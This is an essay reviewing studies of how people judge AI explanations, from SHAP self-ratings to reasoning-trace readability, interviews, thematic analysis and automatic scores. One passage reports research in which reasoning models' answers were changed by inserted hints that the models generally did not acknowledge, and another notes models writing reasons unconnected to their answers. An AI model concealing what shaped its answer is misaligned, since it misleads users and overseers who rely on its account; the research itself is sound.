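People may rate their understanding more accurately after they have had to use it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 40 people in moderated video sessions and 107 people online to study an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. The explanations were SHAP scores, shown as colours. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages, and the researchers told them what some of the ratings meant. For example, a 4 meant that people thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant that they also knew how features might interact.

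| Stage | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Ratings in both groups fell when people found out how many of their eight answers matched the AI's, but not when they took the test. In the moderated group, ratings had also fallen earlier, after people wrote down how the AI worked. This fits what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something until they have to explain it. The online group spent less time writing, about seven minutes compared with 11, and their ratings hardly changed afterward.

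The online group ended with lower ratings than it had given before seeing any explanations, which may have been an overcorrection. People in this group got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. But six of the questions asked them to pick one of five ranges of risk, and a near miss counted as wrong. On those six, their answers were 1.22 ranges off on average, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so a score of three out of eight would make a person's knowledge look worse than it was. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that repeated the rating without seeing any results, so some of the fall might have come from being asked again.

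Six participants who thought aloud showed how people can form a false idea of an AI from accurate explanations. They looked for unusual cases and remembered them as rules. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the AI's prediction.

Average ratings can fall without becoming better at identifying who understands the AI. If everyone lowers their rating by one point, the order of participants stays the same. More encouragingly, participants with fewer correct answers tended to lower their ratings more. But a rating given just after a test score may simply repeat that score. Researchers could check by giving participants a second test and seeing whether the new ratings predict its results better than the first score does.

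## Reasoning traces: ratings of readability and what readers can do

People have to work out an AI's rule for themselves from heatmaps, but many language models now seem to state their reasons in plain words. Before answering, they write a reasoning trace, in which they plan, calculate and often go back over earlier steps. Developers train models to write traces because doing so makes the answers more accurate, but readers often take a trace as an explanation of the answer.

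When people rate a trace highly, they may mean that it is easy to read, that it helps them check the answer, or that it shows how the model produced the answer. Readers are well placed to judge only how easy a trace is to read. They can say whether it seems to help them check answers, but testing whether it does gives better evidence. They can't tell from the text alone how the model produced the answer.

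### Four versions of the same reasoning

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether the traces that are best for training a model are also easy for people to follow. Its questions are about events that overlap in time. One lists ten facts about a man and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

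The researchers compared four kinds of trace:

- full traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its traces to users
- summaries of those traces, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words
- explanations of R1's answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- template traces, in which a program filled in the type of overlap and the relevant facts

The researchers trained four small language models on each kind of trace, always with the correct answer attached, and tested them on new questions. R1's full traces led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Template traces led to the lowest accuracy.

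*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, gives exact figures for template traces. It also covers deliberately wrong versions of these traces, which contained the wrong type of overlap and irrelevant facts but were followed by the correct answer.

| Training material | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3% | 44.7% | 82.9% |
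| Correct template traces | 52.9% | 39.6% | 82.0% |
| Wrong template traces | 63.9% | 45.6% | 79.3% |

The two smaller models did better after training on wrong traces than on correct ones. On the museum question, for example, the smaller Llama model wrote that it needed a fact about the man's work at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly named the museum. A model can therefore learn to write reasons with no evident connection to its answer.

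The researchers then showed each kind of trace to a separate group of 25 people. Each person saw five questions with the facts, the model's answer and a trace, and rated several statements from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated how demanding the task had been.

| Rating, out of 5 | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
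| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Both papers call these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings would be a whole or half number, so they are probably averages.

People clearly found R1's traces the hardest to read. Bhambri and colleagues recommend that developers write separate explanations for users instead of showing them the text that works best for training. The recommendation is sensible, but the results don't show that readability itself makes a trace worse for training. R1's traces go through nearly every fact, while template traces give only the one or two that matter. The extra detail could make R1's traces both more useful for training and more tiring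 to read.

### What people could base a faithfulness rating on

Bhambri and colleagues counted two of the statements as measures of faithfulness: that the reasoning had no major gaps, and that it was consistent with the given facts. Participants could compare a trace with the facts on the screen and judge whether the argument seemed complete, but they had no information about what caused the model's output.

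The ratings suggest that people were judging the argument. They rated summaries 4.54 for having no major gaps and full traces only 3.33, even though a summary leaves out some of the trace's steps.

In one of the five examples, R1 concluded in its trace that the Canadian politician Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau had been both Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate while he was in the House of Commons. In the explanation written afterwards, only the post of Premier counted, because nobody can sit in both chambers. Each participant saw only one kind of trace, so people who read the explanation couldn't tell that it contradicted R1's reasoning.

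"Completeness" and "consistency with the facts" would be better names for these two ratings, since raters can judge both.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people more directly whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation for R1's answers to difficult maths and science problems. People said yes for 56.5% of R1's own traces and for 83% of the explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards to argue for R1's answers.

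The best-rated account of how the AI reached its answer therefore came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. R1's own traces may not be faithful either, so the ratings aren't necessarily in the wrong order, but people had no good basis for judging which account was more faithful.

### Easier to use, but not easier to check

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make reasoning easier to check by changing its format. The language model Llama 3.3 70B solved school maths problems in self-contained steps, with labels for each step's goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on part of a step to see which earlier parts it relied on. They could also correct a step and have the model redo the rest. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (95.9%, compared with 95.3%), but the solutions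 were about three times as long.

In the experiment, 37 people used the new format and 43 saw ordinary reasoning. Each person judged four solutions, two right and two wrong, and tried to correct any they thought were wrong.

| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Accuracy in judging solutions | 62% | 68% |
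| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Success in correcting wrong solutions, among those people | 36% | 60% |

The new format raised ratings of ease of use by about 0.38 standard deviations and ratings of usefulness by about 0.34, which are modest effects. If one person from each group were picked at random, the person with the new format would give the higher usefulness rating about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

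Schröppel reports both gains as significant, but used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. The gain in usefulness would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.09) with the two-sided tests that Schröppel used for accuracy and corrections.

People did slightly worse at judging and correcting solutions with the new format, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible effect on accuracy in judging solutions ranges from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 5. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study doesn't show that the format did harm.

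More worryingly, only 35% of people with the new format spotted at least one wrong solution, compared with 56% of the others. A gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Schröppel excluded 42 of the 122 recruits for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text, which could have made the groups less comparable.

Both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7, although half of the solutions they saw were wrong, so no one would have noticed the problem from the trust ratings.

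Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits of the format. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch when 50 people compared six formats, with one error planted at a known step in some of the traces. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led people to wrongly report errors in correct traces more often.

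### Accepting right and wrong answers

People can also use a trace to decide whether to believe an answer they couldn't work out themselves. Palod and colleagues tested this with high-school graduates and problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight of R1's answers, half of them wrong. The table's last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and is calculated from the other two columns.

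| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with full traces as with arguments for and against the answer, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments helped. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those with full traces accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. The arguments seem to have made people more cautious, which is better if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences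 of a few points mean little.

Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of full traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. People who saw summaries did no better than those who saw only the AI's answers.

Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to which answers to believe. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 86.7% of R1's answers when they found its trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces rated helpful were correct, compared with 44% of the rest. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

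Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people checked factual claims with a language model's help. Their trust was higher when the model's reasoning was correct, but cues about its certainty also raised their trust.

### Which sentences made a difference

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a trace influenced later ones. The researchers used traces that R1 and another open model, Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school maths problems. To check whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

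Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each one, they read a trace up to a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, they saw how the model would have continued without the correct sentence.

People answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to about 40%. People who spent longer on a question or had a technical background did no better. How well people expected to do was also unrelated to how well they did.

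People were 37.8% accurate on R1's traces and 20.9% accurate on Qwen3's. The second figure is worse than guessing, which suggests that some of the wrong options looked more important than the right one.

In one example, the problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that repeats the problem's details, including the 60 metres, is an obvious choice.

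This example also shows a limitation of the method. Deleting the sentence with the 60 metres probably made no difference because the model could still find the figure in the original problem. The model may have used that sentence when it was there, so someone who chose it could be right about where the model got the figure despite being wrong about the effect of deleting it.

Deleting sentences can also make a tiny influence look large, because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word. Suppose a model is 51% likely to continue one way and 49% likely to continue another. If deleting a sentence reverses those figures, the model will write something completely different, and the deleted sentence will count as an influence. This may be why the correct choice in another question was "Okay, let's see." Researchers could measure influence better by generating many continuations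 with and without each sentence and comparing how often the meaning changes.

Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning models use language very differently from people. Their results more directly show that people who read a trace can't predict what deleting a sentence from it would do. That is still a problem for anyone who asks readers to rate how well a trace shows the model's reasoning.

Traces can affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, and the hints reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. When asked about this influence, the models generally didn't acknowledge it. Neither readers' judgments nor the model's own account reliably shows what a trace contributed to an answer, so researchers need to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

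## Interviews and comments: a music recommender and a fake-review detector

Ratings of heatmaps and reasoning traces measured how well people felt they understood a system, but researchers can only learn what people believed the system was doing by asking them.

Interviews about a music recommender revealed specific false beliefs that the ratings did not. Comments about a fake-review detector mostly repeated the ratings, but a few showed the designers what to change. Neither study gives a good estimate of how common a belief or complaint is.

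### Asking why after every song

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested how truthful and how complete an explanation has to be for people to understand a system. They built their own music recommender, so they knew exactly how it worked. Each participant named five artists. The program searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched that list, and picked 20 other artists those users played. It then took the 25 most popular songs by each artist and had 100 decision trees vote on whether the participant would like each one. Each tree was a series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. The participant heard up to eight of the songs with the most votes.

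The researchers varied the explanations' soundness (how truthful each part was) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). Faithfulness includes both, since an explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out most of the system.

| Group | People | Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
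| Medium on both | 5 | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| Sound only | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete only | 4 | A single feature | 15 | Yes |

Everyone also got a full list of the features the program could use. After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had recommended it. This may have made people study the explanations more closely than ordinary listeners would, as thinking aloud may have done in the food study.

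The researchers then marked the answers against the way the program worked. Participants earned points for naming a feature the program used, for saying that the artist came from listeners with similar taste, and for recognising that several features together decided the song. They lost points for naming a feature the program didn't have or describing the process wrongly. Each type of statement counted at most once per song, and answers to a final questionnaire counted too:

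mental-model score = correct statements − incorrect statements, converted to a scale from 0 to 10

Someone who makes ten correct statements and six incorrect ones gets the same score as someone who makes four correct ones and no mistakes. The first person knows more about the program but also has more false beliefs about it, so the two counts are worth reporting separately.

The marking also put the medium group at a disadvantage. Their explanation showed a single path through one decision tree, and answers that described such a path were marked wrong. This was fair because the program used 100 trees, but some people in this group may have scored low despite understanding the explanation they were given.

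### What the remarks explained

The group with sound and complete explanations had three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. Most of the medium group's scores were near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that group to do best. The group with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness.

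Groups of four or five are too small to establish that. Even if the explanations had made no difference, one of the four groups would have taken at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. Participants' comments during the study are more useful than the ranking.

Every participant at some point assumed the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although the full list of features was in front of them. One had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered the lyrics, then read it again and decided "probably not". When the questionnaire asked whether the explanations included every important detail, people gave an average rating of only 13 out of 21. That rating shows that people suspected something was missing, and in the interviews they filled the gap with guesses about details such as lyrics and tone of voice.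 A designer could respond by adding a line such as "The program does not use lyrics or voices."

The interviews also helped explain why some participants lacked trust. The three lowest trust scores came from the complete-only group, whose explanations gave a single feature as the reason for each song. "It says loudness again," complained one of these participants, who couldn't see why the program never used energy. The complaint was justified, because the program did use other features. But the group rated its explanations as slightly more accurate than complete, even though their real fault was inaccuracy. A designer who relied on those two ratings would have added more information and left the misleading reason in place.

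Participants' remarks don't settle every question about causes. People who saw the sample of trees expressed doubts or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times each, compared with 3.3). Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the trees held their attention, noting that they looked at the chart of the whole process only 0.8 times each, compared with 1.4 in the complete-only group. However, the sound-only group never received the chart. If the average of 0.8 includes that group's four members, the other four people who saw the trees looked at the chart about 1.6 times each, slightly more than the complete-only group.

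### Choosing rules from a list

Interviews reveal only what people can put into words, and the written answers in the time-series study may have had the same problem. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, propose a method that doesn't require participants to describe anything in their own words. Participants would see patient profiles and the diagnoses of a mock AI with known rules, then rebuild those rules by choosing from lists. For example, someone might choose "blood glucose is above a certain level" as the condition, "fatigue" as the symptom the AI then checks for, and "more likely" as the effect on a diagnosis of diabetes.

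The researcher would count the correct parts, missing parts and correct connections between them, ideally before and after an explanation. Schrills and Franke argue that counting correct predictions is not enough, because a wrong prediction doesn't show which belief caused it. With their method, nobody would have to interpret free speech either.

They report no data, so we can't tell from their paper whether people would find the lists easy to use. The lists also limit participants to options the researcher has thought of. A researcher who had not thought of lyrics would never learn that people believed lyrics mattered. Interviews are therefore a good way to decide what belongs on the lists.

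### Thematic analysis of five invented comments

Kulesza and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had built the program. Comments about what people want from an explanation have no right answer, and researchers often sort them by thematic analysis. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) describes six phases of this method, though analysts can go back and forth between them.

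The phases are easiest to follow with an example. These five comments about a music app's explanations are invented:

- **A:** "It says I'll like this because it's loud. Half my songs are loud, so why this one?"
- **B:** "Nice and short. I stopped reading them after the second song."
- **C:** "I think it goes by the lyrics, because I kept getting sad songs."
- **D:** "Apparently people like me play this band. Which people?"
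- **E:** "Lovely chart, but I hated the song and it didn't help me fix that."

In the first phase, the analyst reads everything, preferably more than once, and notes first impressions. One might be that B and E both praise the explanation but benefited little from it.

The second phase is coding, which means giving each interesting passage a short label. A passage can have several codes.

| Comment | Codes |
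|---|---|
| A | Reason fits too many songs; wants to know why this song |
| B | Likes the length; stopped reading |
| C | Has own theory about lyrics |
| D | Wants to know who the similar listeners are |
| E | Likes the look; can't use it to change the results |

In the third phase, the analyst groups codes into possible themes. A and D might form "too vague", and B and E might form "looks good".

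In the fourth phase, the analyst checks those themes against the coded passages and then against all the comments. "Looks good" fails because it leaves out the important half of each comment. "Too vague" is closer, but the more specific problem in both A and D is that neither person can check the reason. C fits neither theme. Braun and Clarke warn against dropping comments that depart from the main story, so the analyst keeps C and looks for similar ones.

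In the fifth phase, the analyst defines and names the themes. "Pleasant but not useful" could cover people who like how an explanation looks or reads but do nothing with it, and "no way to check" could cover people who understand the reason but can't test it. In the sixth phase, the analyst writes the report, with quotations and an answer to the research question. Here the answer might be that B and E would have counted as successes on a satisfaction rating.

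Braun and Clarke later distinguished such themes, which each have one idea running through them, from summaries of a topic in *Everything changes… well some things do*. "Comments about length" would be a topic summary, since it could contain both praise and complaints.

Frequency doesn't determine what counts as a theme either. Clarke co-wrote a study of 26 talk shows in which each of the six main themes appeared in between two and 22 shows. A complaint that only two people make about an explanation may still matter most, for example if they noticed that the explanation was false.

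### Whether two coders should agree

Coding the same five comments against a known answer gives a different result. Suppose the app works like the 2013 recommender. A correctly names loudness and D correctly mentions similar listeners, but C wrongly names lyrics. B and E score nothing, although they contain the most useful complaints. Open coding picks up those complaints but can't show that C is mistaken. Researchers who know how a system works can use both methods. Kulesza and colleagues partly did, since they drew their codes for doubts and questions from what participants said.

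The difference matters for a long-running dispute about whether researchers should measure agreement between coders. Kulesza and colleagues did. Two of them independently coded two of the 17 transcripts, and one then coded the rest alone. They used the Jaccard index:

agreement = codes that both coders applied / codes that at least one coder applied

If one coder applies "loudness" and "lyrics" and the other applies "lyrics" and "uncertain", they share one code out of three, so the agreement is 33%. The researchers reached 83%. Unlike kappa, this figure doesn't correct for chance, and it comes from only two transcripts. The check was still necessary, because a score is of little use if it depends on who did the marking.

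Braun and Clarke, by contrast, think that the analyst creates themes rather than finding them in the comments, and that the themes reflect the analyst's training, values and assumptions. Another analyst might group A with E because both people want something the explanation doesn't offer, and to them that would be a different reading, not a mistake. Braun and Clarke call their approach reflexive thematic analysis and distinguish it from versions that aim for reliable coding.

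Both sides are right about different uses. If researchers count codes, compare groups or build a score, they need to know whether another person would get similar numbers. If they only want ideas about what might be wrong with an explanation, high agreement proves little, since two people from the same laboratory may miss the same problems. Changing the explanation and testing it on new people is a better check. Researchers go wrong when they develop themes freely and then report percentages for them without checking the coding.

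### Explanations built from shoppers' own cues

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used interviews to design, rather than test, explanations for software that detects fake product reviews. They asked ten people to think aloud while judging real and fake reviews, then analysed the transcripts thematically.

The interviewees trusted short, plainly worded reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long, polished reviews, contradictions, repeated urging to buy and studio-quality photographs. Naveed and colleagues call these ideas a mental model, but the ideas are about fake reviews, not the AI. The researchers never compared them with how the software reached its decisions.

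They put the cues into instructions for ChatGPT. It had to decide whether a review was real or fake, then name at least two or three cues, say how a person would perceive each one and explain why it mattered. In a second set of instructions, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. In one example, a reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, and ChatGPT called this a contradiction in its explanation.

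This procedure is designed to make explanations plausible, but it doesn't ensure that they are faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't assess faithfulness. The procedure can also pass on people's mistakes. One interviewee, for example, had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the session that they aren't always.

### Written reasons against highlighted words

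166 online shoppers saw six reviews, each with the written explanation and a version of the review with highlighted words. For each review, they answered 13 questions comparing the two, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.03 |
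| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Participants clearly preferred the written explanations. The researchers' tests treated all 996 sets of answers as independent, although each person gave six of them. But the preference is so strong that it would be significant even if each person counted only once.

The study can't show whether the interviews contributed to this preference, because it didn't include a ChatGPT explanation written without the cues for comparison. People may prefer sentences to coloured words. The highlights also came from a different classifier, so participants were comparing two systems as well as two formats. Naveed and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that ten interviews were enough, but the ratings could have been just as high if the interviews had made no difference.

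Five of the six qualities were hardly separate. After allowing for measurement error, the correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, and 0.96 between trust and help with the decision. The researchers suspect a halo effect and treat the order of the qualities as provisional. Mental effort correlated only weakly with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35. This may be partly due to the wording. The answers ranged from "much better" for one format to "much better" for the other, which is confusing after a statement like "It was more mentally demanding to understand the explanation." If some people answered it the wrong way round, that would lower the average, widen the spread and weaken the correlations.

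The study also didn't measure decisions. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody had a chance to reject a wrong answer that came with a convincing explanation.

One of the explanations was wrong in another way. Participants were supposed to be choosing an e-book from the Kindle Store, and the review was a rambling story about a camping trip. The explanation correctly called it fake, but partly because the review didn't mention the Kindle's screen or battery life, which a genuine review of a novel wouldn't mention either.

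### Where the comments repeated the ratings

After the ratings, participants wrote about their overall impressions, the advantages of each format and possible improvements. Naveed and colleagues gave several themes nearly the same names as the rating scales, such as clarity and ease of understanding, or trust and persuasiveness. Participants had already answered 78 rating questions about these qualities, so it's unsurprising that they used the same words. Braun and Clarke criticise analyses that merely reuse the questions put to participants as themes. Naveed and colleagues don't quite do that, but their themes provide little independent support for the ratings.

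People also complained that highlighting did not show why the marked words mattered, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights" giving the reason. Some found the written explanations too long or repetitive. Several wanted short reasons combined with a few highlights, and a small number liked highlighting because it was quick. A developer who saw only the ratings would drop highlighting, but the comments suggest keeping it and adding notes.

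Another theme was that some participants treated the explanation as an account of the AI's reasoning, others used it to judge the review, and many mixed the two. Someone who agrees that an explanation is "clearer" might therefore mean that it makes the AI's decision clear or that it makes the fake easy to see. Asking about each separately would remove the ambiguity. A shopper can check only whether the fake is easy to see, by looking at the review.

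It is hard to tell how widely people held any of these views. The researchers write of a "vast majority" and a "small number" without giving counts, and Braun and Clarke note that such phrases serve to persuade readers that a theme is real. All the quotations come from five of the 166 participants. The mistake about the Kindle doesn't appear in any of the reported themes. Perhaps nobody noticed it, or somebody did but the comment didn't fit a theme.

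### Small samples, volunteers and invented reasons

Critics of qualitative studies often point to their size. Seventeen people are too few to compare four kinds of explanation, but finding out which problems exist takes fewer people than measuring how common they are. If a share p of users has a problem, the chance that at least one of n participants has it is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

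With ten participants, the chance that at least one encounters a given problem is 89% if it affects a fifth of users and 40% if it affects a twentieth. With 17 participants, the figures are 98% and 58%. Small studies are therefore good at finding common problems but unreliable for rare ones.

The formula assumes that participants resemble users. Nine of the ten people in the fake-review interviews were students or researchers, and more interviews at the same university would not have fixed that. Voluntary comments have a similar weakness, because people with strong feelings may be more likely to write them. Researchers can require comments, though some will be filler, or check whether people who commented gave different ratings from those who didn't.

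Analysts can also interpret comments in the way they hope to. The team that designed the written explanations also coded the comments that praised them. Two researchers coded the interviews separately and then agreed on the themes through discussion, which reduces careless errors but not a bias they share. Braun and Clarke argue that no analyst is neutral, so researchers should state their assumptions and choices. Publishing the coded comments would be a stronger safeguard because outsiders could try other interpretations. Naveed and colleagues have published their ratings but apparently not the comments.

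The hardest problem is that people may invent reasons after they have made up their minds. One interviewee took repeated words as a sign of real excitement, but found too much positivity suspicious. Someone with both rules can justify either verdict on an enthusiastic review, so the rules may not have determined the verdict. Researchers could check this by changing only the enthusiasm in reviews and seeing whether people's verdicts change.

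Kulesza and colleagues were less exposed to this problem. They asked about each song right after it played, which left participants less time to develop a story. They also asked about the program's reasons instead of the participants' own, so they could mark an invented reason as wrong. Stated reasons are weakest as evidence when people are explaining their own thinking and nobody has compared what they said with what they did.

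### Language models as coders

Coding by hand limits how many comments researchers can use, and many now give the work to language models. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They studied AI answers to political questions, not explanations, but the method would work for either. Each of 7,434 people rated four answers and had to write at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked in each, which produced 29,736 comments.

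The researchers analysed comments from people who had rated an answer very highly (37% of cases) or very poorly (8%). They gave GPT-5 a random sample of 200 favourable comments and asked for 10 to 20 common reasons, each with a description. They did this three times, repeated the process for unfavourable comments, and merged the lists by hand into 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. A smaller model then checked every comment in the two groups against the matching list. They gave it only the comment, not the AI's answer, so that it wouldn't tick qualities of the answer that the participant hadn't mentioned.

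The results add information to the ratings, which were all strongly related to each other. People who liked an answer mentioned its balance in 66% of cases when it gave both sides and in 14% when it argued one side. A few people disliked balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A low approval score doesn't show whether someone objected to the balance or to bad writing.

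The exact percentages are harder to believe. Among people who liked an AI's ordinary answer, the model found praise for clarity in 82% of comments and praise for a respectful, neutral tone in 75%, so at least 57% must have contained both. Across all the reasons, the average is 4.9 per comment, which is a lot when comments only had to be 60 characters long, or about ten words. Some people surely wrote more, but the model may also have counted reasons that a comment only vaguely suggested.

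Stray and colleagues report no comparison with human coders, so the size of any such error is unknown. Even a low error rate can badly distort the figures for rare reasons:

reported share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a model finds 90% of the comments that give a reason and wrongly marks 5% of the others. The reported share would be 47.5% for a reason that appears in half of the comments, but 6.7% for one that appears in 2%, more than three times the true share. Comparisons between types of answer are safer if the model makes similar errors on each. A gap as wide as 66% against 14% is unlikely to come from coding errors alone.

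The instructions also required GPT-5 to leave out the rarest reasons if it found more than 20, whereas a human analyst might build a theme around two comments that exposed a serious fault. The 55% of comments that came with middling ratings were also not coded, although people with mixed feelings may have the most specific suggestions.

A human check can be small. For each common reason, two people could code the same 200 random comments without seeing the model's answers. The agreement between the two coders would show how clear the description of the reason is, and comparing their codes with the model's answers would give its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Rare reasons need a different sample, because a reason that appears in 2% of comments would turn up only about four times in 200. For those, the coders could read a batch of comments that the model had ticked and a larger batch that it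 hadn't.

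## Building automatic scores from comments, ratings and mental models

Developers who change an explanation method every day can't collect comments on each version, so they still need automatic scores. Human studies can improve those scores. A researcher can turn a complaint into a score for the fault it describes, train a program to predict ratings, or measure whether an explanation helps people predict the AI's outputs.

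Complaints give developers the clearest target. Predicted ratings are the easiest to misuse, because a program that imitates raters also imitates their mistakes.

### Turning one complaint into a score

One participant, rating a system's output for a HotpotQA question about two players, complained that it gave a correct answer for one of them "and only one explanation". Schuff and colleagues suggest a score that measures how much the question and answer overlap in meaning, but they did not build it. Building it would take four steps.

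The first step is to measure how common the fault is. Two coders read a random sample of answers and note how many things each question asks for and how many the answer covers. If they find the fault in 9 of 300 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 5.6%.

The coders should also look for the cause. HotpotQA systems can return only "yes", "no" or one continuous piece of text, so they can't name two clubs that appear in separate articles. If this limit explains most cases, the developer should change the answer format before working on a score.

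The second step is to define the score. Researchers usually measure overlap in meaning by having a language model turn each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. That doesn't fit this complaint well, because an answer that merely repeated the question would get full marks. A simple count is closer to what the participant meant:

completeness = things the answer covers / things the question asks for

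These examples are invented:

| Question | Answer | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Which clubs did Silva and Moore join in 2010? | Santos | 1/2 |
| Which clubs did Silva and Moore join in 2010? | Santos and Leeds | 2/2 |
| Who is older, Silva or Moore? | Moore | 1/1 |

The last question names two players but asks for only one, so a program that checked for both names would mark down a correct answer.

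The third step is to test the score on answers from new systems. People would judge each answer and could mark it "partly correct". Most test questions should ask for several things, since otherwise people would give nearly every answer a 1, leaving little variation for the score to correlate with.

The last step is to retest the score later. Schuff and colleagues accept a "grace period" when a task is new and has too few systems for a proper test, but they want regular checks after that. Optimizing for completeness could produce another example of Goodhart's law. Once teams try to raise it, a system might learn to name a club for every player, even if the club is wrong, and completeness would rise without people finding the answers any better.

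Even a good completeness score would cover only half of the participant's complaint. The participant also wanted an explanation for the second player, which would need a separate check of the supporting facts.

### Scores that began with observed faults

Schuff, Adel and Vu took a similar route in 2020, but started from their own reading of system outputs instead of users' complaints. They found "silent facts", which a system used without showing them, and "unused facts", which it showed although they had nothing to do with the answer. This led to LocA, which checks whether answers appear in the chosen facts, and to the removal test FARM:

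FARM = share of answers that change after deleting chosen facts / (1 + share that change after deleting other facts)

For a standard system, deleting up to four chosen facts changed 77.1% of the answers, and deleting up to four others changed 16.4%. Its FARM score was therefore 0.771 / 1.164, or 0.66.

The standard system took 11.6% of its answers from outside the facts it showed. The researchers built another system that selects facts first and answers only from those, which cut the figure to 1.5%. It was one of two systems whose answers people judged better than the standard system's, despite a lower joint-F1.

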